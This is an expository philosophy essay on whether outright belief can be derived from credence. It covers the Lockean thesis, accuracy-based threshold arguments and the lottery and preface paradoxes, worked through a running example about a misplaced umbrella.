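# From Credence to Belief and Back: Whether Outright Belief Can Be Derived from Degrees of Confidence, and the Norms for Moving between Them

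## Belief, credence and the questions about how they are related

Epistemologists describe a person's opinions in two ways. Belief, also called outright or full belief, is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking something to be true, such as that Vienna is the capital of Austria or that the shops open at nine. Credence is the person's degree of confidence in such a claim, represented by a number from 0 to 1. Most people seem to have both. Philosophers still disagree about how the two are related and whether a rational person's beliefs could be worked out from her credences alone.

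Philosophers have mostly studied belief and credence separately. *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* (Hájek and Lin 2017) contrasts a traditional epistemology, which works with belief and knowledge, with a Bayesian epistemology, which works with credence. Traditional epistemologists ask where knowledge comes from and whether sceptical arguments undermine it. Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century statistician Thomas Bayes, ask how a rational agent's credences should fit together, how she should revise them and how they should guide her decisions. The two sides have not always been on good terms. Richard Jeffrey, a leading Bayesian, thought that the theory of subjective probability had already "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief, while Terence Horgan has compared Bayesian epistemology to alchemy. A rule for deriving belief from credence would let each side use the other's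 results, which is much of the reason people want one.

Take an everyday case. Maya gets home one wet evening without her umbrella. She remembers hanging it on a chair in the café where she had lunch, and she does not remember picking it up again, so she believes that it is at the café. She disbelieves that it is at her office, which is to say that she believes it is not there. On whether the café is still open she has no view either way, and there she suspends judgement: she believes neither the proposition nor its negation. (The definition is a thin one. It also covers someone who has never thought about the café's hours.)

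These three labels don't capture how confident Maya is. She also believes that she owns an umbrella, and she is much surer of that than of where it is. Suppose her credence is 0.90 that it is at the café, 0.06 that it is on the bus, and 0.04 that it is at the office. She could not find these figures by introspection, and Hájek and Lin point out that many Bayesians regard exact credences as posits of an idealized model. One traditional way to measure a credence is to ask for the highest price a person would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true. But the price is only a measure of the credence. Genin and Huber, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, observe that someone may happily bet $5.50 against $4.50 on sunshine tomorrow and sensibly refuse to bet $550 against $450, though her confidence in the sunshine has not changed.

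### The norms for credence

To state the norms, start with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is the way things are. Maya's list has three entries: café, bus, office. A proposition is then a set of possibilities, the ones in which it is true, so that "it is at the café or on the bus" is the set containing the first two. Write W for the whole list and Pr(A) for the credence in a proposition A. Rational credences, on the standard view, obey the axioms of probability:

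- Pr(A) is never less than 0.
- Pr(W) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

Maya's credence that the umbrella is at the café or on the bus must therefore be 0.96, and her credence that it is not at the café must be 0.10. It also follows that if A entails B, Pr(A) cannot exceed Pr(B).

The best-known argument that people's credences should obey these rules is the Dutch book argument, which Lin works through with small numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Suppose Maya had a credence of 0.75 that the umbrella is at the café and 0.30 that it is not, which add up to 1.05. If her credences fix the prices she finds acceptable, she would pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the umbrella is there and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is not. She would spend $105 and collect $100 wherever the umbrella is, so she would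 be certain to lose $5.

The betting argument faces well-known worries. A person who hates gambling may turn down both bets whatever her credences, and avoiding a loss of money looks like a practical reason for what was meant to be a norm of good thinking. Some Bayesians therefore prefer an argument from accuracy, which goes back to James Joyce. He proved that, given certain conditions on how to measure a credence's distance from the truth, for any credences that break the axioms there are others that are at least as accurate in every possibility and more accurate in some. Most people looking for a rule that links credence to belief take the axioms for granted.

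The other core norm concerns change. The café's owner rings Maya to say that she has looked everywhere and the umbrella is not there. Conditionalization tells Maya to drop the café to 0 and to scale up what remains until it sums to 1. Bus and office had 0.06 and 0.04, a total of 0.10, so each grows tenfold, to 0.6 and 0.4. In general, on learning E and nothing stronger, one's new credence in A should be one's old credence in A given E:

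Pr(A | E) = Pr(A and E) / Pr(E), provided that Pr(E) is greater than 0.

The rule is intuitively appealing because it leaves the ratio of bus to office at 3 to 2, as it was before the call. The call rules out the café but gives Maya no reason to favour either remaining place over the other.

The rule applies when she becomes certain of E. If the line was bad, the call might raise her credence that the umbrella is not at the café to only 0.8. Under Jeffrey's generalization of the rule, she then keeps the ratios between her credences the same within each side of the question. The café gets 0.2, and the bus and the office share the other 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 2, so they get 0.48 and 0.32.

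After a clear call, Maya no longer believes that the umbrella is at the café, and she may well suspend judgement about whether it is on the bus or at the office. Her credences in those two possibilities are now 0.6 and 0.4, but the arithmetic that yields these values does not determine whether 0.6 is enough for belief.

### The norms for belief

Belief has its own norms, which come from logic. One of them, consistency, requires that all of a person's beliefs could be true together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true at once, but the three together could not.

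Closure requires a person to believe whatever follows logically from her beliefs taken together, including their conjunction. If Maya believes that the umbrella is at the café and that the café opens at eight, she should believe that the umbrella is at a café that opens at eight. A person's beliefs can be consistent without being closed, as when she believes each of two compatible claims but suspends judgement on whether both are true.

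When a set of beliefs meets both requirements, there is a single strongest proposition that the person believes. It is true in at least one possibility, and she believes exactly what it entails. Genin and Huber call this deductive cogency. If, before the phone call, Maya's strongest belief about the umbrella is that it is at the café, then she also believes that it is at the café or on the bus, that it is at the café or the office, and that it is in one of the three places. She believes nothing else about where it is.

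If belief must be closed under logical consequence, people must believe every theorem that follows from what they already accept, and real people don't. But the probability axioms idealize in the same way. An agent who obeys them gives equal credence to any two logically equivalent sentences, however hard the equivalence is to see, so it would be unfair to hold the idealization against belief alone.

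The two sets of norms conflict only when beliefs are combined. Inference from a single belief causes no conflict, because a consequence is never less probable than the proposition that entails it. But if Maya has a credence of 0.9 in each of two unrelated propositions, her credence in their conjunction should be 0.81, and it should keep falling as she adds more such propositions. Under closure, she should nevertheless believe the conjunction if she believes the parts. The lottery and preface paradoxes both arise from this conflict.

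### Four questions

"How is belief related to credence?" can mean at least four things, and arguments about one of them often slide into another.

The first question is whether belief and credence both exist. Jeffrey doubted that there is much to belief once we have credences, and Richard Holton has argued that human beings do not form credences at all. If both exist, a second question is whether one reduces to the other, so that having a belief consists in having a certain credence, or the reverse. Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, separates these questions and adds that rejecting reduction leaves open how far the attitudes diverge in practice. They could be distinct states of mind that always change together.

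These are questions about what minds are like. The remaining two are about what is rational. One is which combinations of belief and credence are coherent at a single time, and the other is which moves from one to the other are reasonable. An answer to the first does not settle the second. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.9 that the umbrella is at the café and also believes that it is there. She might have weighed her memories, arrived at 0.9, and formed the belief on that basis. Or she might have settled on the belief first and then raised her credence to suit it. She ends up with the same combination either way, and one can approve of that combination without approving of both ways of reaching it.

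A belief and a credence can also agree without being rational. Someone who is highly confident that astrology works, and believes that it does, has a matching belief and credence. The belief is still faulty because, as Kiesewetter and Worsnip say of astrology, the available evidence is strongly against it. The usual norms connecting the two attitudes are therefore stated in terms of rational credence, meaning a credence that fits the person's evidence.

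### The threshold view and the Lockean thesis

The most natural proposal about belief and credence is that belief goes with high credence. One version is about how the two are related in people's minds, and the other is about how they should be related.

The threshold view, the version about minds, holds that believing something simply is having a credence in it at or above some threshold t. Richard Foley, who gave the proposal its modern form, wrote that talk of belief is "a simple way of categorizing our degree of confidence". On this view, "Maya believes it" relates to "Maya's credence is 0.9" much as "Maya is tall" relates to her height in centimetres.

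The Lockean thesis is the norm that one should believe a proposition just in case one's rational credence in it reaches the threshold. Foley named it after some suggestive remarks in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. If the threshold is 0.95, someone who has a rational credence of 0.99 in a proposition but does not believe it is irrational. The norm explains why, so she is not a counterexample to it. She would be a counterexample to the threshold view, on which no such person is possible. Both claims would be false if a perfectly rational person could have high credence without belief, and Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, argues that this is possible even where the credence is 1.

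Foley moved from the threshold view, a claim about minds, to the Lockean thesis, a norm. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, presents the norm as a powerful implication of the threshold view. In one sense it plainly is, because if believing is having a high credence, then it is rational to believe exactly when it is rational to have a high credence. But as Jackson argues, the norm follows so easily because it has become trivial. Suppose that to believe something is to have a credence of at least 0.85 in it. Maya's credence that the umbrella is at the café is 0.90, so she already believes that it is there, and there is no further step for a norm to require of her.

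Jackson says the norm is then "trivially satisfied", which is slightly too strong. A friend of Maya's with the same evidence, whose credence is 0.90 when the evidence supports only 0.50, believes something she should not. But her mistake is overconfidence, which already violates the norms for credence, so the Lockean thesis adds no new way of going wrong.

One way to try to keep the threshold view and still have an informative norm is to set one threshold for belief and a higher one for rational belief. Jackson mentions this option but knows of nobody who defends it. If the thresholds are 0.70 and 0.95, Maya's credence of 0.90 is an irrational belief, even if it is exactly the credence her evidence supports. The same state would then be correct as a credence but mistaken as a belief, and she could correct the mistake only by moving her credence away from what the evidence supports, which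 is hard to accept. Anyone who wants the Lockean thesis to be a substantive claim therefore has some reason to think that belief is something over and above high credence. Jackson concludes that the thesis fits most naturally with dualism, the view that both attitudes are real and neither reduces to the other.

The Lockean thesis also does not imply that credence comes first, because "just in case" means "if and only if". Most defenders of the thesis probably think that the norms for credence are basic and that belief follows, but one could instead hold that a person should first get her beliefs right and then be confident of what she believes. So even if the thesis is true, those who want to derive belief from credence still need to argue that credence comes first.

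### Narrow and wide scope

A last distinction concerns what such a norm asks of a person who violates it. Suppose that somebody's credence in a proposition has reached the threshold and she does not believe it. Two norms would both find fault with her:

- Narrow scope: if your credence in A is at least t, then rationality requires you to believe A.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if your credence in A is at least t, you believe A.

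In the narrow-scope norm, the requirement applies only to the second half of the conditional. In the wide-scope norm, it applies to the whole conditional, so one can satisfy it by making either the first half false or the second half true, as Worsnip (2015) explains in *Narrow-scoping for wide-scopers*. The wide-scope norm therefore forbids having the credence without the belief but leaves open which of them to change.

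The standard argument for wide scope is the bootstrapping problem, which *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* illustrates with a murder. If you want to poison your wealthy aunt, you ought to use cyanide. You do want to poison her. On the narrow reading, it follows that you ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. John Broome's remedy was to apply the "ought" to the whole conditional: you ought to ensure that, if you want to poison her, you give her cyanide. You can then comply by giving up the wish. The same problem arises for credence. If tea leaves have made a man 0.97 confident that his horse will win, a narrow-scope norm with a threshold of 0.95 requires him to believe it. Under a wide-scope norm, he can instead become less confident, which is the better course.

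The Lockean thesis avoids this particular problem because it applies only to rational credence, and the gambler's credence is not rational. This restriction also shrinks the difference between the wide-scope and narrow-scope norms. Suppose that Maya's credence is 0.97 and her evidence supports exactly that. The wide-scope norm on its own would let her comply by lowering her credence, but the norms for credence forbid this, so she can properly comply only by forming the belief.

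The choice of scope matters more if the norm is about moves than if it is about states. People who have the credence but lack the belief violate a norm about states in either version. If the norm is about moves, the narrow version requires someone with the credence to form the belief, while the wide version doesn't specify whether she should form the belief or change the credence. Someone who hopes to derive belief from credence needs the move to go from credence to belief. She must either defend a narrow-scope norm or explain why the credence should stay where it is while the belief adjusts, for example by appealing to the evidence, as in Maya's case.

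## The simplest rule: believe what is probable enough, and where to set the threshold

Suppose we set our credences by the evidence and adjust our beliefs to fit them. To derive a belief from a credence, we still need to know how much credence is enough. After the café owner's call, Maya's credence that her umbrella is on the bus is 0.6. Should she believe that it is there?

The Lockean thesis makes rational belief depend on a threshold of confidence, which Foley's own formulation leaves open. He wrote that believing a proposition is rational just in case one's rational confidence in it is high enough "to make our attitude towards it one of belief". If, as the threshold view holds, belief is just confidence past a certain point, anyone who already has a theory of rational credence needs no second theory of rational belief and only has to ask which credences are high enough. Foley admitted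 that nobody can identify the exact degree of confidence at which belief begins, but he did not count this against the thesis, because everyday talk of belief is vague as well.

Thresholds of 0.5 and 1 both look wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, someone about to toss a fair coin would have to believe that it will land heads and also that it will land tails. With a threshold of 1, Maya should never have believed that the umbrella was at the café, and the rest of us would have to give up most of what we believe. Douven and Rott note in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs* that most philosophers reject a threshold of 1 as too sceptical. It is at least not arbitrary, though. For lower thresholds, Rosanna Keefe asks why belief should begin at 0.75 and not at 0.749.

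The usual answer is that belief has no exact threshold, just as no exact height makes someone tall. Brian Weatherson has objected that no plausible account of vagueness supports this answer, and Lee (2017), in *On the Arbitrariness Objection to the Threshold View*, replies to him. But even if the threshold is vague, its approximate location still needs explaining. Everyone knows that the threshold for tallness in adults is nowhere near 1.20 metres, even though nobody can say exactly where it is. A defender of the Lockean thesis should likewise have some reason for placing the threshold for belief near 0.7, say, or near 0.95.

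### A belief as a bet on the truth

The best-known attempt to supply such a reason treats a belief as a gamble on being right. In his lecture "The Will to Believe", William James told would-be knowers to believe truth and shun error. A person could achieve the first aim perfectly by believing everything and the second by believing nothing, so she has to decide how much each matters. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) represents these aims by assigning a number to each attitude a person might take to a true or a false proposition. The method goes back to Carl Hempel in 1962 and Isaac Levi in 1967. More recently, Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2015) and Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* have used it to derive a threshold.

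Let T be the score for believing something true and F the score for believing something false, where T is positive and F is negative. Not believing a proposition scores 0, whether or not the proposition is true. Now take a proposition in which someone has credence c. The score that she should expect from believing it is

cT + (1 − c)F.

She does better to believe it than not to when this is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in c gives c(T − F) > −F, and because T − F is positive she can divide both sides by it:

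c > −F / (T − F).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. Suppose a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −4, so T = 1 and F = −4. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.8. Before the phone call, Maya's credence that the umbrella was at the café was 0.90. Believing it had an expected score of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.5, so she was right to do so. Her credence of 0.6 in the bus gives an expected score of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so she should suspend judgement on that question.

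The threshold t depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If the two are equal, t is one half, and if the penalty is larger, t is above one half. Dorst uses a fair coin to argue that the penalty must be larger. With T = 1 and F = −4, someone who believes both that the coin will land heads and that it will land tails scores −3 however it lands, and would do better to believe neither. If a true belief instead scores 4 and a false one −1, the threshold drops to 0.2 and believing both guarantees a score of 3. Since it is unreasonable to believe both, Dorst requires the penalty for error to exceed the reward for truth, an attitude that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes as a sort of epistemic conservatism.

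The result extends from one proposition to all of a person's beliefs if the score of a set of beliefs is the sum of its members' scores, because she then maximizes the total by deciding each case separately. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, calls this the Easwaran-Dorst theorem: a set of beliefs has the highest expected accuracy exactly when it includes every proposition with a credence above t and none with a credence below t. When a credence is exactly t, believing and not believing have the same expected score, so the theorem supports only an "almost" Lockean thesis. Easwaran proved it first, but he takes beliefs as basic and treats the probabilities as a convenient summary of them, whereas Dorst starts from credences.

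### The assumptions behind the theorem

The derivation weights each outcome by the person's credence, which makes sense only if her credences obey the probability axioms. Joyce defended the axioms by arguing that credences that violate them are less accurate than some alternative. Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*, found a gap in arguments of this kind once people have beliefs as well. If beliefs must change when credences cross a threshold, then moving to more accurate credences may force a person into worse beliefs. Dorst answers by first comparing credences with beliefs held fixed, which yields the axioms, and only then asking which beliefs those credences favour. This seems right, since the first step does not require the Lockean thesis.

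Adding up the scores of single beliefs is more contentious, because the value of a belief may depend on what else the person believes. Dorst argues that there is a threshold even if it does. If someone forms her beliefs one at a time, everything else is settled when she reaches the last proposition. Believing it would then make her beliefs better by a definite amount if it is true and worse by a definite amount if it is false, so there must be a threshold for it. Any proposition could have come last, and the order in which she considers them should not affect what it is rational for her to believe. Dorst concludes that each proposition has its own threshold, whatever else she believes.

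It is less clear that his opponents have to accept the last step. Suppose a true belief in A scores 1, or 2 if the person also believes B, because B makes A more illuminating. A false belief in A scores −4 whether or not she believes B. Her credence in A is 0.75, and B is worth believing regardless of A. If she considers A first, her expected score for believing it is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so she doesn't. If she considers B first, her expected score for believing A is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so she believes both. Dorst would rule out such scores because they make the order matter. But she could avoid the dependence on order by comparing whole sets of beliefs at once. She would then choose the set containing both A and B, and the threshold for A would still depend on whether she believes B.

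Another assumption is that every truth is equally valuable and every error equally bad. Dorst drops this one himself, because a single threshold does not fit the way people talk about what they think. In one of his examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. If asked who you think will win, you would presumably say Steve, although he will probably lose. If one person, Peterson, holds all the other 520 tickets instead, Steve's chance is still 0.48, but hardly anybody would say they think he will win.

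Dorst's explanation is that a question changes which truths are worth having. Suppose a true belief about who wins initially scores 1 and a false one scores −2. The threshold is then 2/3, and people believe nothing about Steve's prospects. Asking who will win invites them not to worry too much about being wrong. If the penalty shrinks from 2 to just under 0.923, the threshold falls below 0.48, which is low enough for them to believe that Steve will win. In the version with Peterson, the threshold only has to fall below 0.52, and the answer is Peterson. If Steve had five tickets and everyone else one, the penalty would have to shrink to less than 1/190 of the reward before anyone named him, so people say they have no idea unless the questioner insists on a guess.

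To stop anyone from believing both that Steve will win and that he will lose, Dorst coordinates the two sets of scores so that whenever the threshold for a proposition is t, the threshold for its negation is above 1 − t. If a credence of 0.48 is enough to believe "Steve will win", then 0.52 is not enough to believe "Steve will lose". The same device could make informative truths worth more than dull ones, as Levi wanted.

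Variable thresholds make it much easier to fit the rule to almost any set of beliefs, and Dorst raises this worry himself. With one threshold for everything, someone who believes that it will rain and snow must also believe that it will snow, because the second proposition is at least as probable as the first. With two thresholds she can believe the first without the second. Dorst replies that the thresholds are not free, because the purposes of an inquiry fix the scores. That is a fair reply as far as it goes, but it changes what one needs to know in order to work out somebody's beliefs. Her credences are no longer enough, and one also has to know which question she is trying to answer. (On some views one has to know the practical stakes as well.)

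The last assumption is that only accuracy counts. Hempel, Levi and Patrick Maher all asked what a person should believe given what she values in a belief, and none of them arrived at the Lockean thesis. Dorst says this is only because they restricted the choice in advance, for example to sets of beliefs closed under logical consequence. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.9 in each of three independent propositions. With T = 1 and F = −4, believing each one has an expected value of 0.5. Her credence in all three together is only 0.729, so believing their conjunction has an expected value of −0.355. If only accuracy counts, she should believe each of the three but not their conjunction, and closure forbids that combination.

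Dorst does not impose closure because he sees no accuracy-based reason to. His argument is only as strong as the claim that accuracy is all that matters, and Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) doubt that claim in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*. Anyone who also values coherence among beliefs will want to know why it should not count.

### Why should errors cost more than truths earn?

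The formula turns a ratio into a threshold, but somebody has to supply the ratio. Steinberger (2018), in *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism*, argues that people who care only about accuracy cannot even show that the penalty should be larger than the reward. Here are the options for someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads:

| What she believes | Truth earns 1, error costs 4 | Truth earns 4, error costs 1 |
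|---|---|---|
| Heads, and also tails | −3 for certain | 3 for certain |
| Heads only | 1 or −4, expected −1.5 | 4 or −1, expected 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Dorst rejects the right-hand column because, he argues, believing both is less accurate than believing neither. But he accepts that accuracy cannot be measured until somebody has weighed truth against error. By the right-hand scores, believing both is more accurate. Steinberger is surely right that Dorst's argument for the weights presupposes them.

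A person who believes both sides knows that one of her beliefs is false, but that does not make her irrational by the accuracy theorist's own standard. By that standard, a set of beliefs is irrational when one particular alternative beats it in every possible outcome. In each outcome some other set would have served her better, but it is a different set each time. Accuracy theorists cannot tighten the standard here without also condemning every inconsistent set of beliefs, and they permit some of those. Insisting that beliefs fit the evidence does not help either, because the evidence may well require a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, and with the right-hand scores someone with that credence still does best to believe both.

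Easwaran's more interesting defence is that the larger penalty is only a convention about which attitude to call belief. Consider somebody who scores by the right-hand column and so takes a certain attitude to every proposition in which her credence is above 0.2. She takes it to both heads and tails, so it looks less like belief than like not having ruled the proposition out. The absence of this attitude looks more like belief. She lacks it towards a proposition when her credence in it is below 0.2, and so her credence in the negation is above 0.8. By lacking it she saves 1 if the proposition is false and forgoes 4 if it is true. If we redescribe her as believing the negation, she gains 1 when her belief is true and loses 4 when it is false, so she was already a cautious believer whose attitudes were oddly labelled.

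Steinberger replies that the relabelling works only if there are just two attitudes to label. If belief, disbelief and suspension are three separate attitudes, Easwaran has to add that a person believes a proposition if and only if she disbelieves its negation. This is plausible, but no consideration of accuracy supports it, so it rules out believing both sides only by stipulation. The relabelling also doesn't help if reward and penalty are exactly equal. In 2020, Matthew Hewson replied to Steinberger by changing the test for when one set of beliefs beats another, so that accuracy theorists no longer need the larger penalty to rule out believing both sides.

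Easwaran's answer seems good enough for someone who doesn't insist on deriving everything from accuracy, since it is reasonable to say that an attitude people can sensibly take to both sides of a coin toss is not belief. But the threshold could still be anywhere above one half. A penalty of 1.1 for every 1 of reward gives a threshold of about 0.52, and a penalty of 1,000 gives 0.999. James thought the balance between penalty and reward depended on a person's "passional nature", her intellectual temperament. If he was right, two people with the same evidence and credences can reasonably differ in what they believe, and nobody could work out their beliefs from their credences without knowing how much each minds being wrong.

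### Beliefs that avoid a sure loss

A second argument for the threshold doesn't rely on credences. *Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems* (Rothschild 2021) characterizes the sets of beliefs that fit the Lockean thesis by the bets that go with them, much as the Dutch book argument does for credences. In Rooyakkers's account of the details, for a given threshold t, someone who believes a proposition is willing to pay $t for a bet that returns $1 if it is true, and someone who doesn't believe it is willing to sell that bet for $t. Larger and smaller bets scale in proportion.

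Suppose a friend of Maya's is sure that the umbrella is at the café, on the bus or at the office, but also believes, for each place, that it is not there. With a threshold of 0.8, he pays $0.80 for a bet on each of these three beliefs, or $2.40 in all. Each bet pays $1 if the belief is true. Exactly two of the beliefs are true wherever the umbrella is, so he collects $2 and is certain to lose $0.40. With a threshold of 0.6, he would pay only $1.80 for the same bets and be certain to gain $0.20.

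The difference is whether any probabilities fit his beliefs. The probabilities of his three beliefs must add up to 2, so they cannot all be 0.8 or more, but they can all be above 0.6, for instance if each place has a probability of 1/3. Rothschild proved the general result that a set of beliefs avoids a guaranteed loss at threshold t exactly when some probability function gives at least t to everything in the set and at most t to everything outside it. One half of the proof is easy. If such a function exists, none of the bets has a negative expected return according to it, but a collection of bets that loses money in every outcome would have to include one that does. The other half needs a result from linear algebra. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) had already found matching probabilities at a threshold of one half for beliefs that meet certain logical conditions.

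Rothschild also showed that the betting test and the accuracy test agree. A set of beliefs faces a guaranteed loss at t exactly when, by additive scores that yield that t, some other set is more accurate in every outcome. In the friend's case, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 4, his three beliefs together score 2 − 4 = −2 wherever the umbrella is, and he would do better to drop them all. (Rooyakkers extends the results to plans for revising beliefs.)

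The theorem requires only that some probability function fits the beliefs, not that the believer's own does. After the phone call, Maya's credence that the umbrella is at the office is 0.4. Suppose she nevertheless believes that it is there, along with everything that follows. A function that gives the office a probability of 1 fits her beliefs, so these bets cannot guarantee her a loss, even though the belief is a bad one by her own credences. Rothschild's result is therefore a test of whether beliefs fit together, not a method for getting from a person's actual credences to her beliefs. Such a method still needs something like the expected-accuracy argument, which requires a ratio of penalty to reward.

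### Which number?

Several philosophers have nonetheless proposed a figure for the threshold. Douven and Rott collect the proposals, and we can use the formula for t to work out how bad a false belief is according to each. The last column gives the number of errors a person should expect among a hundred beliefs if her credence in each is exactly at the threshold.

| Threshold | Source | Cost of an error if a truth earns 1 | Expected errors in 100 beliefs |
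|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Alexander Pruss's minimum penalty, put into Easwaran's formula | 2.59 | 28 |
| 0.9 | Mark Kaplan; Paul Moser and Jeffrey Tlumak; Henry Kyburg | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | Foley | 99 | 1 |

The lowest figure is the only one of the three with a derivation behind it. Pruss argued that the penalty must be at least 1/(ln 4 − 1) times the reward, which is about 2.59, and Douven and Rott put this into Easwaran's formula to get a threshold of at least 1/ln 4, or 0.7213. But Pruss was writing about being *certain* of a falsehood. Someone who believes a thing with a credence of 0.75 is not certain of it, so it takes a further argument to carry his ratio over to belief. (Another lower bound, 0.618, comes from work on how beliefs should change with new evidence.)

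Legal scholars have recommended 0.9 as a reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", which gives that threshold some outside support. But judges tend to convict when they are about 80 per cent sure, according to a study that Douven and Rott cite. I doubt either figure bears much on belief.

A juror can believe that the defendant committed the crime and still vote to acquit, because a wrongful conviction does far more harm than a mistaken opinion.

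All these figures may be far too high for what people ordinarily call belief. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that belief is weak, and Dorst builds on their examples. Suppose three horses are about to race, and their chances of winning are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. When asked which horse they think will win, most people name the first without hesitation, although it is more likely to lose than to win. "Think" doesn't seem to mean something weaker than "believe" here, since it sounds wrong to say "Tim thinks the dog is outside, but he doesn't believe she is." It sounds just as wrong to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think so." If thinking is believing, people believe some things in which their credence is below one half.

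Asked which horse they are *sure* will win, people say that they aren't sure of any. Dorst uses this to answer the objection that the question about the horses forces people to give an answer they don't believe. Their readiness to answer that question therefore has something to do with the word "think". But some of his own examples suggest a higher threshold. If he were told that a new particle exists with a probability of 0.9, he would not yet say that he thinks it exists.

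These examples are good evidence about the verb, but it is less clear that they concern the attitude philosophers have wanted to derive from credence. Williamson (2020) observes in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that philosophers who discuss the norms of belief often explain that they mean outright belief. Someone who names the first horse while giving it a 0.45 chance of winning hardly takes it to be true that the horse will win. If asked where she thinks her umbrella is, Maya might well answer that it is on the bus, but with a credence of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8, she does not believe that it is. Dorst would say that the question has lowered her threshold. Alternatively, she may have offered her best guess while still suspending judgement.

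## Testing the threshold: the lottery and the preface

Any threshold below 1 allows people to believe things that might be false. The risk of error in a single belief may be tiny, but a person has many beliefs, and closure requires her to believe their conjunction too. Two puzzles from the 1960s, the lottery and the preface, show how improbable that conjunction can be.

### A hundred tickets

Henry Kyburg presented the lottery puzzle at a conference in 1959 and published it in a book two years later (Makinson 2012, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*). His best-known version has a million tickets, but a hundred are enough. Suppose Maya knows that the lottery is fair and that exactly one ticket will win, and let the threshold for belief be 0.95.

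1. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99. By the Lockean thesis, she should believe that it will lose.
2. The same reasoning applies to ticket 2 and to every other ticket.
3. By closure, she should believe the conjunction of these hundred beliefs, which is that every ticket will lose.
4. She is certain that one ticket will win, so she should believe that too.
5. The beliefs in steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, and consistency forbids her to hold both.

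A higher threshold fails too if the lottery is larger. With n tickets, her credence that any given ticket will lose is 1 − 1/n, which reaches the threshold t once n is at least 1/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.95 fails with 20 tickets, 0.99 with 100 and 0.9999 with 10,000. Since a lottery can be any size, every threshold below 1 fails for some lottery.

Maya runs into trouble well before she reaches the contradiction. Her credence that the first two tickets will both lose is 0.98, and her credence that the first five will all lose is 0.95. When she adds the sixth, it drops to 0.94, which is below the threshold, so closure requires a belief that the Lockean thesis rules out. This conflict depends on the half of the thesis that makes high credence necessary for belief. The five-step argument uses only the other half, that high credence is sufficient.

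### A book with mistakes in it

David Makinson was a graduate student who had never heard of Kyburg's lottery when he noticed something odd in a mathematics textbook. Its author, R. L. Wilder, thanked his colleagues in the preface and took the blame himself for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Wilder presumably believed each statement in the book, and yet he also believed that some of them were false. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, argued that an author like this may be entirely reasonable. If readers found mistakes in her earlier books, she has good grounds for expecting some in the new one. But her beliefs cannot all be true. (Frank Ramsey had already remarked in 1929 that we can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each".)

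Makinson's puzzle contains no numbers, so applying it to the Lockean thesis requires adding some. Suppose a book makes 100 probabilistically independent claims, and its author has a credence of 0.99 in each. Her credence that they are all true should then be 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Closure requires her to believe that the book is free of error, even though she thinks an error is more likely than not.

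At a threshold of 0.95, she does not believe Wilder's statement in the preface that the book contains a mistake, because her credence in it is only 0.63. She would believe it only if the book made at least 299 such claims. The shorter book is still enough to show that closure conflicts with the Lockean thesis.

Maya can fairly easily give up her belief that ticket 1 will lose and say only that it very probably will. The preface writer can't so easily give up her claims, which are the results of her research, and if 0.99 is too low for belief, she will have little left to write. The conjunction of her claims might also be true, whereas Maya knows that hers is false. So the lottery makes people doubt that high credence is sufficient for belief, and the preface makes them doubt that it is necessary. Foley said that the two together "create a pincer movement on the Lockean thesis".

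Maya's beliefs are also probabilistically dependent on one another, unlike the author's. If Maya learned that tickets 1 to 99 had lost, she would be certain that ticket 100 had won, but if the author learned that her first 99 claims were correct, her credence in the last would still be 0.99.

### Believing the parts without the whole

Kyburg responded by giving up closure. He joked that people who insist on conjoining all their beliefs suffer from "conjunctivitis". Foley and David Christensen have also rejected closure, and Dorst's accuracy argument supports them. Each belief carries a small risk of error, and these risks accumulate in a conjunction, so it seems right that someone could be confident enough to believe each part but not the whole.

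How fast the risks build up is easy to calculate. Call 1 minus a person's credence in a proposition its improbability. Then

improbability of (A and B) = improbability of A + improbability of B − improbability of (A or B).

The improbability of a conjunction is never more than the sum of the improbabilities of its parts, whether or not they are independent. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in each of five propositions must have a credence of at least 0.95 in all five together. The lottery is the worst case because the improbability of the conjunction equals that sum.

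Makinson concludes that conjunction is a "lossy" rule, like the compression of a digital photograph. It does little harm if the original beliefs are highly probable and the rule isn't applied too often. He considers it much less dangerous than assuming that whatever is probable on some evidence will stay probable when more evidence comes in. A single new fact can reduce a high probability to 0, as the café owner's call did in the case of Maya's umbrella. Conjoining two beliefs can't do that if each has a credence above one half. Teng (2012) similarly looks for conditions that limit the joint risk, so that restricted forms of the rule can be reinstated.

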